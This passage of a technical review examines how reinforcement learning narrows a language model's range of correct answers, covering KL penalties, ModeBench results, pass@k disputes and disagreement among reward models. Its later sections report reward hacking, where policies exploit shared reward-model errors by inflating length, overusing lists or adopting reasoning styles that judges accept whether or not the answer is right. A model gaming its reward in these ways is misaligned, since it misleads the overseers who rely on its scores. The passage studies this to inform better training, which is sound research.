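This is the *filtered model*, the starting model restricted to its correct outputs. Of all the policies that are never wrong, it is the closest to the starting model. β affects only how many errors remain. In this example, the best policy is correct 73% of the time at β = 1, about 90% at β = 0.45 and 99.995% at β = 0.1. Dymetman notes that the same β produces different accuracy for different starting models. A starting model that is right only 10% of the time would need a β of about 0.23 to reach 90%.

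In theory, then, weakening the KL penalty removes mistakes without changing the variety among correct answers. Dang and colleagues prove a matching result for training. If REINFORCE with a KL penalty converges to a policy, that policy keeps the starting model's proportions among the correct answers. They view this pessimistically because it also means training can never make a model more varied than it started.

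This is hard to square with Sinha and colleagues' statement that their equation holds regardless of KL regularization. They add the condition that the objective must still be expected return, and a KL penalty changes the objective. The equation survives only if the advantage includes the penalty. For each answer, one has to subtract

β · [ log(p_i / π_ref,i) − KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

This penalty reduces the probability of any answer that has grown more than its rivals. Suppose the earlier model, which started at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, now gives the two correct answers 80% and 20% of the time and makes no mistakes. The reward no longer changes the ratio between them, but with β at 0.1, the penalty lowers the log-ratio at a rate of 0.031, back toward the starting ratio of 1.5. The penalty therefore changes where training settles as well as slowing the collapse.

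With β at 0.001, however, the same calculation gives a rate of 0.0003, while the reward's early push toward the front-runner was 0.05. A weak penalty therefore lets the lead grow while the model is still making mistakes, then takes a very long time to undo it. The correction also weakens as an answer becomes rare, because the answer's probability multiplies its update. A real training run could easily end long before the penalty restores the original proportions.

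In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. They plotted runs from several seeds, with β, the weight on the KL penalty, between 0.001 and 0.03. All but one of the runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model already preferred. A strong enough initial preference could explain the runs that ended on 1, but not any that ended on 2, because the best policy under the penalty never reverses the starting model's ranking of the two answers.

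In a simpler setting, the penalty works as the formula predicts. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) tests GRPO on a task with 100 possible actions, where two separate regions earn a reward. GRPO keeps both regions whenever β is above zero.

The same paper shows that the preserved ratio is a property of the reward, and that some ways of training on correct answers don't preserve it. In self-distillation, a copy of the model receives one of the model's own correct answers as an example and then scores new attempts word by word. It gives higher scores to attempts that resemble the example than to equally correct ones that take another approach. Most of the examples are also answers the model already gives often. The best policy under this method can therefore be more concentrated than the starting model,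 and in the 100-action test it collapsed onto one region at every β.

### When the model cannot represent the target

The formula for the best policy assumes that a model can divide its probability among answers in any way. Language models build answers one token at a time, and they may be unable to produce some divisions. Dymetman argues that a small β is dangerous in that case, because the best policy the model can achieve may be nothing like the filtered model.

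In the five-output task, one candidate model is right 93% of the time and keeps almost the same proportions as the filtered model. Another is right 98% of the time but gives a single output 88% of the time. The second earns 0.05 more reward and diverges from the starting model by 0.78 more, so it scores higher whenever β is below about 0.064. The filtered model would score higher than both, but if the model being trained can't represent it, a small gain in accuracy outweighs almost any loss of variety when the penalty is weak enough. Always giving the same answer is an easy way to be accurate, since the model only has to memorize one sequence of tokens.

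Dymetman tested this on sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last digits match, so nine of the 27 are correct. The trained model could see only the previous digit when choosing the next one, which means that it had forgotten the first digit by the time it chose the last. Exact gradient ascent gave these results:

| β | Most common sequences after training |
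|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 000 (99.6%) |

The model's limited memory explains only the drop from nine correct sequences to three. If the model is never wrong, each middle digit must always follow the same first digit, so it can produce at most three of the nine. But a model that copies the previous digit can divide its answers among 000, 111 and 222 with perfect accuracy, and its penalty is lower than that of a model that always gives 000. This model could therefore have represented better policies than the nearly pure 000 policies at β = 0.1 and below, but training got stuck before reaching them.

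Dymetman reports the same kind of failure in a model with full memory, which could represent the filtered model exactly. With a small β, the steep early gain from avoiding mistakes pushed the policy toward a single sequence before it could approach the right proportions. Starting from a solution found with a moderate β greatly reduced the problem. This implies that lowering β gradually could keep more variety than starting with a tiny β.

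It is unclear how far this applies to real language models. A transformer can use all the text it has generated so far, so it doesn't have the toy model's limitation. But researchers suspect that even a simple check, such as whether a text contains a certain word, can produce a filtered model that no ordinary language model can match exactly. Dymetman describes the argument as a qualitative prediction, and nobody has measured the size of the gap for the checkers developers use.

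### Near-ties and the strength of the penalty

GX-Chen and colleagues make a stronger claim, which is that collapse is often the correct solution to the problem developers pose. Even perfect optimization with unlimited computing power would produce it. Their argument starts from the ratio of two answers under the best policy:

log( p_β(y₁) / p_β(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β

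If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, a common setting, the policy that maximizes the objective makes the higher-reward answer about 10⁴³ times more likely than the other. That policy effectively gives only one of the two answers.

This argument is convincing for rewards that vary continuously, such as reward model scores, because two good essays will almost never get exactly the same score. The penalty's strength, β, acts much like a tolerance for differences in score. Suppose two answers were equally likely before training, and one scores 0.01 lower than the other. At β = 0.1, the lower-scoring answer is only about 10% less likely under the best policy. At β = 0.001, it is 22,000 times less likely. Weakening the penalty therefore narrows the range of answers that count as equally good in practice, even when the difference between them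 is too small for anyone to care about.

For a right-or-wrong reward, the second term in the equation vanishes and the claim is weaker. GX-Chen and colleagues count a policy as diverse only if every high-reward answer has a high probability, so a starting model that prefers one correct answer 15 to 1 leads to a target that fails their test. But the target is no more lopsided than the starting model, so "Designed to Mode Collapse" in their title means here that the objective doesn't correct the starting model's imbalance. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) had used the same formula to explain why the penalty *prevents* collapse. The two papers agree on the mathematics, but Korbak and colleagues compare the trained model with the starting model, while GX-Chen and colleagues compare it with an even division among all good answers.

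β also settles contests between quality and familiarity. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, an answer with a reward of 0.75 starts out nearly seven times as likely as one with a reward of 1. Above β = 0.132 the best policy favors the familiar answer, and below it the better one. The most even division between the two is at that exact value, and no single β would balance every such pair.

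### Changing the objective

If the ordinary reward doesn't specify how to divide probability among correct answers, a developer can add a rule that does. Sinha and colleagues propose *inverse probability scaling*, which divides each answer's reward by the policy's current probability of giving it, so rare correct answers get a larger reward than common ones. In the three-answer example, the log-ratio of the two correct answers' probabilities initially falls at a rate of 0.2, whereas it rose at 0.05 under ordinary training, and the policy moves toward an even split between them.

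In practice, the method estimates each probability by counting answers within a group, and it sets a floor on the estimate so that a single rare answer doesn't cause a huge update. The researchers trained Gemma-3 4B on puzzles with a known list of valid solutions. The share of those solutions that the trained model could produce rose from 16% with GRPO to 44% with this method on one kind of puzzle, and from 32% to 90% on another. The method increases variety only among the things it counts. In the grid with two destinations, for example, the agent kept visiting both but still used only a few of the paths to each.

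The method makes each answer's probability proportional to its reward, which is a drawback when rewards are graded, because an answer worth 0.5 would appear half as often as one worth 1. An earlier forum post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, proposes a method with a similar property. It changes the advantage so that a reward can add only a fixed amount to an answer's logit. A commenter objected that total collapse is desirable when the choice is between saving a life and committing murder. In the post's experiment, a tiny transformer avoided collapse, but the results varied between trials and the model may have been drifting toward random play.

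GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which keeps the KL penalty but adjusts the reward to cancel the starting model's bias toward some good answers over others. MARA takes the good answer with the highest probability under the starting model as a reference. Every other good answer gets a bonus of β times the logarithm of the reference's probability divided by its own. In Dymetman's example, the reference is the second output, with a probability of 0.22. At β = 0.1, the first output gets a bonus of 0.079 and the third a bonus of 0.020, which makes all three equally likely under the best policy. In the test with 1 and 2, many MARA runs gave the two answers almost equally often.

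Lochab and colleagues add a penalty for using the correct answers unevenly. They argue that even use helps if circumstances change. If two of the six colorings were later ruled out, a model that uses all six equally would still succeed two thirds of the time, while a model that always gives A would always fail if A were one of the two ruled out. The weakness is that someone has to decide what counts as a different answer. A model that spread its answers evenly over every correct string of text would mostly produce odd wordings, so their theory groups together solutions that use the same reasoning strategy.

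Dymetman prefers to target the filtered model directly, using the *forward* KL divergence. This averages over the filtered model's answers instead of the policy's own, so it penalizes a policy for leaving out any answer the filtered model would give. When the model can't represent the target, this favors variety over correctness. In the three-digit test, the best policy by this measure kept far more of the variety but was correct only about 39% of the time, barely better than the starting model's 35%. Intermediate versions of the divergence trade variety against correctness.

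Most of these changes make each model's behavior more varied by shrinking the set of optimal policies. Any division of probability among the correct answers maximizes the ordinary reward, but only an even division maximizes Lochab and colleagues' objective. Runs that reached that optimum would therefore all behave alike, whatever their seeds, and each model would give as wide a range of answers as possible.

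## How many correct answers survive reinforcement learning in practice

d'Aliberti and colleagues built ModeBench to measure how many different correct answers a model still gives, which a checker that only marks answers right or wrong can't do. ModeBench's checkers also identify which solution the model found. The benchmark has five kinds of problem at up to five levels of difficulty. The last column gives the average number of known solutions per problem at the easiest level.

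| Domain | Task | What makes two solutions different | Known solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | Finish coloring a partly colored graph | The colors | 6.3 |
| Countdown | Combine given numbers to reach a target | The calculation, ignoring the order of sums and products | 4.5 |
| Python | Write a one-line function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers | The four divisors | 229 |
| MathIR | Solve an equation by choosing steps from a menu | The equations along the way | 5.0 |
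| PantryPlan | Choose ingredients that meet nutritional limits | The set of ingredients | 18.2 |

Diversity is again the chance that two correct answers differ in mode. If q_c is the share of a model's correct answers that use solution c, that chance is

1 − Σ q_c²

It is zero if every correct answer is the same and 1 − 1/m if the answers are spread evenly over m solutions. The *effective number of modes* is 1/Σ q_c², which equals m for an even spread.

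Counting the different correct answers in a batch would confuse variety with accuracy. Suppose a model is right 10% of the time and divides its correct answers evenly between two solutions. Eight attempts produce 0.67 different correct solutions on average. After training, the model is right 90% of the time but uses one solution for 95% of its correct answers. The average rises to 1.31, nearly double, even though the effective number of modes has fallen from 2 to 1.1.

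### Fewer solutions after training

d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO and two related methods. Dr. GRPO leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and MaxRL gives each correct answer more weight when correct answers are rare. Across three methods and five domains, diversity fell in 14 of 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After Dr. GRPO, it did so for as few as 22.

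The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, lost about 99% of its diversity on average, while models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights lost 51% to 65%. Size may not be the only reason for this difference, because the 3B model trained at no more than half the learning rate of the others.

Changing how the trained models sampled their answers restored little of the variety. *Temperature* is a setting that makes unlikely words more or less probable when a model writes. The researchers tried six temperatures on the 0.5B model after Dr. GRPO training, and its diversity on graph coloring never exceeded 0.021.

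### Models that are nearly always right

Seven models from leading developers, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered about 99% of questions correctly at the first three levels once the researchers ignored formatting differences. Their average diversity ranged from the equivalent of 1.17 effective modes for Claude Opus 5 to 1.47 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The most varied model with fewer than 2 billion weights had the equivalent of 2.3 effective modes, but it was right only 27% of the time.

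More attempts recovered few of the missing solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted 32 problems from each domain and level, 512 times per problem. It found an average of 1.3 of roughly 355 known solutions on the third level of Python problems, and an average of 2.5 colorings on the easiest graphs. A coloring with a 1% chance of appearing in each attempt would appear at least once in 512 attempts 99% of the time, so the colorings it never gave were probably much rarer. The results were less extreme in PantryPlan, where the model found about five to seven sets of ingredients per problem and was still finding new ones at the end.

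These results can't show how much of the concentration comes from RL, because the researchers tested only the finished models. The prompts also caused some of the concentration. When the researchers removed hints about how to solve the MathIR problems, the number of different solutions among eight correct answers from GPT-5.6 Sol rose by about 0.9.

An easier way to get some of the variety that one model lacks is to ask a second model, since different models tend to settle on different answers. When the researchers compared sets of four correct answers, taking two from each model still added between 0.07 and 0.18 distinct solutions per problem, so the gain doesn't come only from one model making up for the other's mistakes.

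### Practicing rare solutions

d'Aliberti and colleagues' own remedy is to store solutions and train on them again. The first time the model finds a new solution to a training problem, the program saves one example of it, up to 16 per problem. Ordinary RL continues, but each update also raises the probability of the saved solutions to one problem. Each saved solution has the same weight, so one that the model found once gets as much practice as one it found hundreds of times.

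Replay breaks the cycle in which common answers get more reinforcement because the model samples them more often. Adding replay to Dr. GRPO raised Qwen2.5-3B's diversity by an average of 0.13 and its chance of getting at least one correct answer in eight attempts by 28 percentage points. The gains were 0.09 and 15 percentage points with MaxRL.

To check whether the equal weights mattered, the researchers also replayed solutions in proportion to how often the 0.5B model found them. Equal weights produced about 0.3 more solutions per problem, with no detectable difference in accuracy. But replay can't preserve a solution the model never finds, and on MathIR it left the model with close to one solution per problem. The Python gains depend on which solutions count as different. If a divisor and its partner (such as 2 and 9 for 18) count as the same choice, a gain of 0.43 solutions at the second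 level shrinks to 0.08.

### What the KL penalty preserves

In theory, a KL penalty preserves the starting model's proportions among correct answers, so it should help most when the starting model already gives varied answers. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested six penalty strengths, from β = 0.001 to 0.3, on Qwen2.5-0.5B and compared the results with Dr. GRPO plus replay. The table shows results for the strongest penalty, where success means at least one correct answer in eight attempts.

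| | Diversity with penalty | Diversity with replay | Success with penalty | Success with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | 0.93 | 0.56 | 83% | 80% |
| MathIR | 0.10 | 0.04 | 21% | 82% |

The starting model had a diversity of 0.91 on PantryPlan, so staying close to it preserved a wide range of good answers. The starting model was bad at MathIR, so staying close to it kept performance poor. On graph coloring, keeping the model close to its starting point did not match replay's combination of accuracy and diversity at any strength tested.

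A weak penalty can even accompany a loss of range. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) added a penalty with β = 0.001 to GRPO. The model's accuracy on a single attempt was almost the same as without the penalty, but it solved far fewer problems when given 128 attempts at each. Theory explains why such a small β might not help, but not why it would hurt, and the comparison covers only one value of β.

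### When accuracy collapses too

Narrowing can come before a much worse failure. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained Qwen and Phi models and found that accuracy often rose for a while and then dropped abruptly. This happened with GRPO, two of its variants, and GRPO plus either a KL penalty or a similar penalty.

They attribute the drop to *strategy collapse*, where a strategy is a group of responses whose probabilities rise and fall together during training. In tests on math problems, these groups broadly matched recognizable solution methods. In their theory, training concentrates probability on one strategy for each problem, but a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to stay accurate across many problems. Accuracy falls when too few remain.

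The claim that accuracy requires variety seems too strong as a general rule. A model with one reliable method for each problem could be right every time, and the leading models on ModeBench come close to that. Huang and colleagues allow an exception when there are few possible answers, as on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test. Their proof that a fixed penalty can't always prevent collapse assumes that one strategy earns sufficiently more reward than the rest, so it doesn't cover exact ties.

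A ModeBench run suggests a different explanation. When d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on MathIR with MaxRL, its success rate in eight attempts rose from 23% to 37%, then fell to zero, with all 4,096 final test answers wrong. With replay, the same model reached 74%, although its diversity was only 0.017. Repeated training on known correct answers apparently prevented the failure but preserved little variety. This was one seed, and the cause may differ from the one in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

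Huang and colleagues also propose a warning signal. For each of the G responses in a group, v is the change to the model's output scores that would make that response more likely. The signal is

|v₁ + … + v_G|² / (|v₁|² + … + |v_G|²)

The signal is about 1 when the changes are unrelated and G when they are identical. In the training runs, it passed an alarm level of 1.013 early on and rose sharply before accuracy fell.

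The proposed remedy, Mesh Learning, uses another language model to suggest four methods for solving each training problem. It then penalizes the model being trained if its correct solutions by one method gain probability faster than those by the others. On the 2026 AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics exam, Qwen3-4B scored 56.7% with Mesh Learning and 43.3% with the best ordinary training method, a difference equivalent to four of the exam's 30 problems. Adding the suggestions to GRPO without the penalty left accuracy at 43.3%, so the suggestions alone weren't enough.

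### Does RL add abilities or concentrate existing ones?

Most mathematics tests accept only one final answer, so ModeBench's measure doesn't apply to them. Researchers instead use *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score for a test is the average over its problems. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on one problem from 20% to 80% and lowers it on another from 1% to zero. Its average pass@1 rises from 10.5% to 40%, but its pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%. Losing the second problem costs only half a percentage point of average reward, so at a tolerance of 1 point, a model that never solves it can still count as equally good.

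Yue and colleagues found this pattern in 2025 and started a dispute about what RL does. They compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva test, a starting model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. The gap widened with more training steps. In one run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts kept falling.

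With so many attempts, a model could reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the starting model's reasoning on the hardest AIME problems it had solved. For five of the six problems they could judge, at least one attempt reached the answer by sound reasoning. On that exam, the trained model solved hardly any problems that the starting model couldn't. They concluded that RL made existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones. *Distillation*, which trains a model on a stronger model's worked solutions, raised the score at every number of attempts.

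Critics argue that this describes ordinary RL recipes and needn't hold for all of them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that a problem the model never solves provides no useful reward, so standard training can't learn from the problems that call for new reasoning. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) gets around this by training in stages, and its trained model solved every problem in an artificial family designed to require new strategies. A project called ProRL trained for much longer than usual. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that ProRL's model could then solve some problems that extensive sampling from the starting model had not solved. *RL Grokking Recipe* adds that ProRL's gains included letter puzzles on which the starting model did poorly.

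The loss of coverage also varies with the task and method. In *PRISM* (2026), RL raised pass@64 on mathematics for an ordinary fine-tuned model but lowered it on programming in all four settings. d'Aliberti and colleagues found that Dr. GRPO lowered pass@32 on four of six mathematics tests. On one of them, AMC23, the score fell from 87.5% to 76.7% with Dr. GRPO but only to 85% with MaxRL. Yue and colleagues had found little difference between six algorithms, but MaxRL wasn't among them. MaxRL gives extra weight to rare successes, which may help a model keep solving problems that it would stop solving after ordinary training.

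Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested how much narrowing the gain in accuracy requires, using 120 AIME problems and Qwen3-4B before and after RL. They built a hybrid that compares the two models' most likely next tokens at each step. Where these differ, which happens for about 4% of tokens, the hybrid uses the RL-trained model's token. Otherwise, it samples from the starting model.

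| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| After RL | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

The hybrid kept nearly all the accuracy gain and solved more problems than the trained model in 256 attempts. Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole response, with a 92% chance of the trained one, matched the hybrid's pass@1, but its pass@256 was only 61.5%. The hybrid's responses were also more varied than the trained model's. In 16 responses, the starting model produced 15.6 different openings, the hybrid 9.7 and the trained model 3.2.

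Much of the narrowing therefore seems to be a side effect that isn't needed for accuracy. But the hybrid runs both models at every token, so it needs more compute, and its lead over the starting model at 256 attempts could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a better hybrid doesn't prove that RL created new reasoning, because the trained model's choices might only help the starting model reach solutions it could already find.

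The two sides of the dispute are compatible. Ordinary RL on small open models mostly shifts probability toward solutions they can already find, and some rare solutions disappear. Longer or staged training can make new problems solvable. None of these experiments covers the much larger RL runs at leading companies.

### When a lost alternative matters

A model that always solves for x by the same steps still serves someone who only wants the value, but having several solutions matters more when circumstances change. To test this, d'Aliberti and colleagues removed an option, such as a color or an ingredient, after the model had answered. With four correct answers from each model, adding replay to Dr. GRPO raised the chance that at least one was still valid by 20 percentage points on graph coloring and 10 on PantryPlan. On MathIR, where replay had preserved little variety, the gain was 0.1 points.

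Alternatives also matter when correct answers differ in quality, because a model that settles on the first good answer it finds may never discover a better one. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on problems such as route planning, where many answers are valid but few are close to the best. The method adds a term to GRPO that keeps the probabilities of sampled answers in line with their rewards. On text problems, this raised average solution quality from 40.1% to 43.9% on a scale based on near-optimal solutions.

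Narrowing can also halt learning, because a model that repeats itself rarely produces the mixed groups of right and wrong answers that GRPO and its variants need. In the 0.5B model's Python runs with Dr. GRPO, only 1.5% of groups were mixed, and with every seed the model ended up repeating one response to each problem.

Preserving every correct answer isn't always desirable, though. d'Aliberti and colleagues warn that a solution can pass the checker and still be risky or costly. The checker then misses something that matters, and the answers it accepts could include some that a developer would want training to remove.

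## Reward models that agree on their training data and disagree elsewhere

A short program can check whether a graph coloring is valid, but nobody knows how to write one that recognizes a good summary or a tactful reply, so developers train a reward model on people's preferences and use its scores as the reward. The reward then depends on the reward model's random seed and starting model as well as on the preferences.

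### From comparisons to scores

The training data are usually pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the response that a person or an AI model preferred. The reward model is typically a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for response y to prompt x. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which the probability that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

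P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of beating the other. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. The loss is the average of −log P(preferred response beats rejected response). If 73% of raters prefer one summary to another, the loss on that pair is lowest when the preferred summary scores one point higher. Like pretraining loss, this loss has a definite target, so reward models that fitted enough comparisons perfectly would have to agree about the responses in them.

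Reward models that agree on their training data could still differ by a constant. Adding the same number to the score of every response to a prompt changes neither the loss nor the optimal policy. But it causes problems when combining several reward models by taking their median or lowest score. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

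The comparisons provide much less information about responses unlike the ones people compared, and optimization tends to produce such responses. The simplest method is *best-of-n* sampling, in which the policy generates n responses and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. A response can score highest because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and choosing from more candidates favors both. RL goes further by changing the policy, so high-scoring responses become common even if they rarely appeared in the preference data. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy earns a high score by exploiting errors in the reward.

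### Twenty-five reward models from one recipe

Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether reward models that did equally well on held-out comparisons would also score optimized responses similarly. They pretrained T5, an early Google language model, five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion weights, using a different random seed each time. They then fine-tuned each copy into five reward models per task, again varying the seed, which gave them 25 reward models per size for each task. The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a conversation, and writing summaries that are consistent with their source.

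The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out data. At the largest size, they predicted the preferred Reddit summary 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The table shows how often two of these models picked the same summary from a set of candidates.

| Candidates | Different pretraining seeds | Same pretraining seed | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 86% | 50% |
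| 4 | 62% | 74% | 25% |
| 16 | 40% | 57% | 6% |
| 64 | 26% | 43% | 2% |

The falling percentages exaggerate the growth in disagreement, because chance agreement falls too and a set of 64 summaries may contain several good ones. A fairer test is how highly other reward models score the chosen summary. When one model picked the best of two summaries, models with a different pretraining seed scored its choice 0.15 points lower than it did. With 64 candidates, the gap was 0.53 points. The selecting model's own score also improved more with more candidates, and at every number of candidates, the improvement was about 76% as large when scored by models with a different pretraining seed and about 89% as large when scored by models with the same seed. Choosing from more candidates therefore widened the disagreement roughly in proportion to the gain in the selecting model's own score.

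RL had a more serious effect. Every 2,000 steps, pairs of reward models ranked five of the policy's summaries of each post, and their rankings became less similar as training went on. Similarity fell most with a weak KL penalty, and it was lower between reward models with different pretraining seeds. Some of the decline could have a harmless cause, since a narrower policy may write five similar summaries that are hard to rank.

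The scores from a larger reward model, which the researchers used as a judge, are harder to explain away. The next table shows the judge's average score for Reddit summaries from policies trained with the smallest reward models. Higher scores are better, and each ensemble averages the scores of five models.

| KL penalty (β) | Single reward model | Ensemble, same pretraining seed | Ensemble, different pretraining seeds |
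|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.97 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| 0.3 | −0.78 | −0.79 | −0.78 |
| 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |

Weakening the penalty at first improved the summaries, but at β = 0.01 the policies trained with a single reward model did much worse than those with the strongest penalty, even though they scored higher on the reward they were trained on. Larger reward models were less prone to this problem, and at the largest size even a single reward model gave its best result at β = 0.01. The judge was trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the reward models' errors. Evaluation with a separate language model not trained on those data showed more reward hacking.

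### Why averaging helps only partly

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of those mistakes. When a single reward model of the largest size chose the best of 64 candidate Reddit summaries, the judge preferred its choice to a summary from the starting model 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining seed and to 90% for an ensemble whose members had different pretraining seeds.

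The shared seed matters because members that start from the same pretrained network already represent text in the same way and therefore tend to extend the preferences to unfamiliar responses in the same way. This fits the earlier finding that copies of a language model that share part of their training disagree less than fully independent runs.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula that shows how much averaging can achieve. Suppose that J reward models each have errors with variance σ², and that the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ (rho). The variance of the average's error is

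σ² · (1/J + (J − 1)·ρ/J)

and the expected disagreement, measured as the members' variance around their average, is

σ² · (1 − ρ) · (J − 1)/J

The variance that shows up as disagreement and the variance that remains after averaging add up to σ². With five members and a correlation of 0.2, 64% shows up as disagreement and 36% remains. With a correlation of 0.8, only 16% shows up as disagreement and 84% remains. For a given σ², an ensemble whose members agree more is therefore less trustworthy. Afrin and Shihab also prove that an error that all members share can't be detected from their scores alone. If every member overrates long summaries by the same amount, their scores are identical to those of accurate models in a world where long summaries are better.

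Under their assumptions, when an ensemble picks the best of K candidates, the average amount by which it overrates its choice is at most

√(2 · v · log K)

where v bounds the spread of the average's error. If v equals the variance above, a single model picking from 64 candidates overrates its choice by at most 2.9σ. Five members with a correlation of 0.5 lower that to 2.2σ, and infinitely many lower it only to 2.0σ. The limit grows slowly with K, but RL can be worse than this kind of selection because the policy learns from earlier scores which errors pay.

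*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) gives a more optimistic result. It proves that averaging n reward models brings the trained policy's reward closer to what the true reward would have produced, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many models would halve the gap. The paper describes its assumptions as mild, but averaging can remove the whole gap only if the models' errors cancel out, and errors shared by every model do not.

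Eisenstein and colleagues found several such mistakes. About 8% of the replies in the helpfulness data used a list format. After RL, the share rose to about half when training with three of the five reward models or with the ensemble of all five. Under the ensemble, summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. When the reward was for consistency with the source, the summaries became short and left out numbers, presumably because making fewer claims leaves less room for error. According to the researchers, members of an ensemble disagree about borderline cases but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the data.

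Greater diversity doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small Qwen model on grade-school mathematics. In the basic version, the reward was how confidently the model judged its own answers correct. Even when three models from other families joined it as judges, the reward eventually kept rising while accuracy fell, because the policy had found styles of reasoning that most of the judges endorsed whether or not the answer was right. These judges were prompted language models without preference training, so the result may not carry over exactly to reward models. In a version with one judge, showing it the true answer for 1% of the problems largely prevented the collapse, which seems to have helped more than adding three judges.

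In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same set of roughly 50,000 comparisons and measured how much their scores for a single response varied. The variance ranged from 3 to 14 and averaged more than 4. A variance of 4 means a standard deviation of two points, and under the Bradley–Terry model, a response with a two-point lead has an 88% chance of being preferred. The lead of preferred responses over rejected ones also varied substantially between models, so their scores differed by more than a constant offset.

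The ten reward models were not fully independent, because they shared one frozen network and differed only in their final layers, which had 2,048 weights each. Those layers trained for half a pass through the data, so some of the variation may be left over from their random starting values. Fully separate models could also differ in ways this setup can't detect.

Banerjee and colleagues then made the KL penalty stronger for responses whose scores varied more. They trained 80 copies of GPT-2, a small older language model, with this penalty and 80 with an ordinary one, using the average of the ten scores as the reward for both. A larger reward model scored 29% of the copies with the ordinary penalty below the starting model, compared with 5% of those with the adjusted penalty. Average quality was about the same, but the standard deviation between copies fell from 0.28 to 0.11. Adjusting the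 penalty for uncertainty therefore made separate runs more alike, though it does not protect against errors that all ten reward models share.

### The same preferences on different base models

The effects of seeds vary unpredictably from run to run, but the choice of pretrained model, or base model, can push every reward model built on it in the same direction. Christian, Thompson and colleagues studied ten leading open reward models, some based on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma, in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). Earlier work had found that two reward models from one developer, trained on the same preferences, gave very different scores to one-word answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based model scored versions of "Freedom" highest, and the Gemma-based one favored versions of "Love".

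A test for a wider pattern used a list of words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. *Agency* words, such as "success" and "freedom", concern individual goals, while *communion* words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. Across 27 versions of the question, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed in 27 questions about the worst thing, as it should if the scores reflect something like a value. The differences were moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. On average, the ten top-scoring words included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models. Communion words were therefore more common than agency words in both groups, but by a smaller margin for Llama-based models.

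The same split was already present in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma gave to these words before anyone turned them into reward models. To find the words that distinguished the two most, Christian and colleagues calculated

½ · (p + q) · log(q/p)

where p is Gemma's probability for a word and q is Llama's. The first factor keeps words that neither model would use from dominating the results. If Gemma gave a word 20% and Llama gave it 60%, the score would be 0.44. If they gave it 0.001% and 0.01%, it would be about 0.0001, although the ratio is larger. Out of more than 85,000 possible tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the second lowest, after a formatting symbol.

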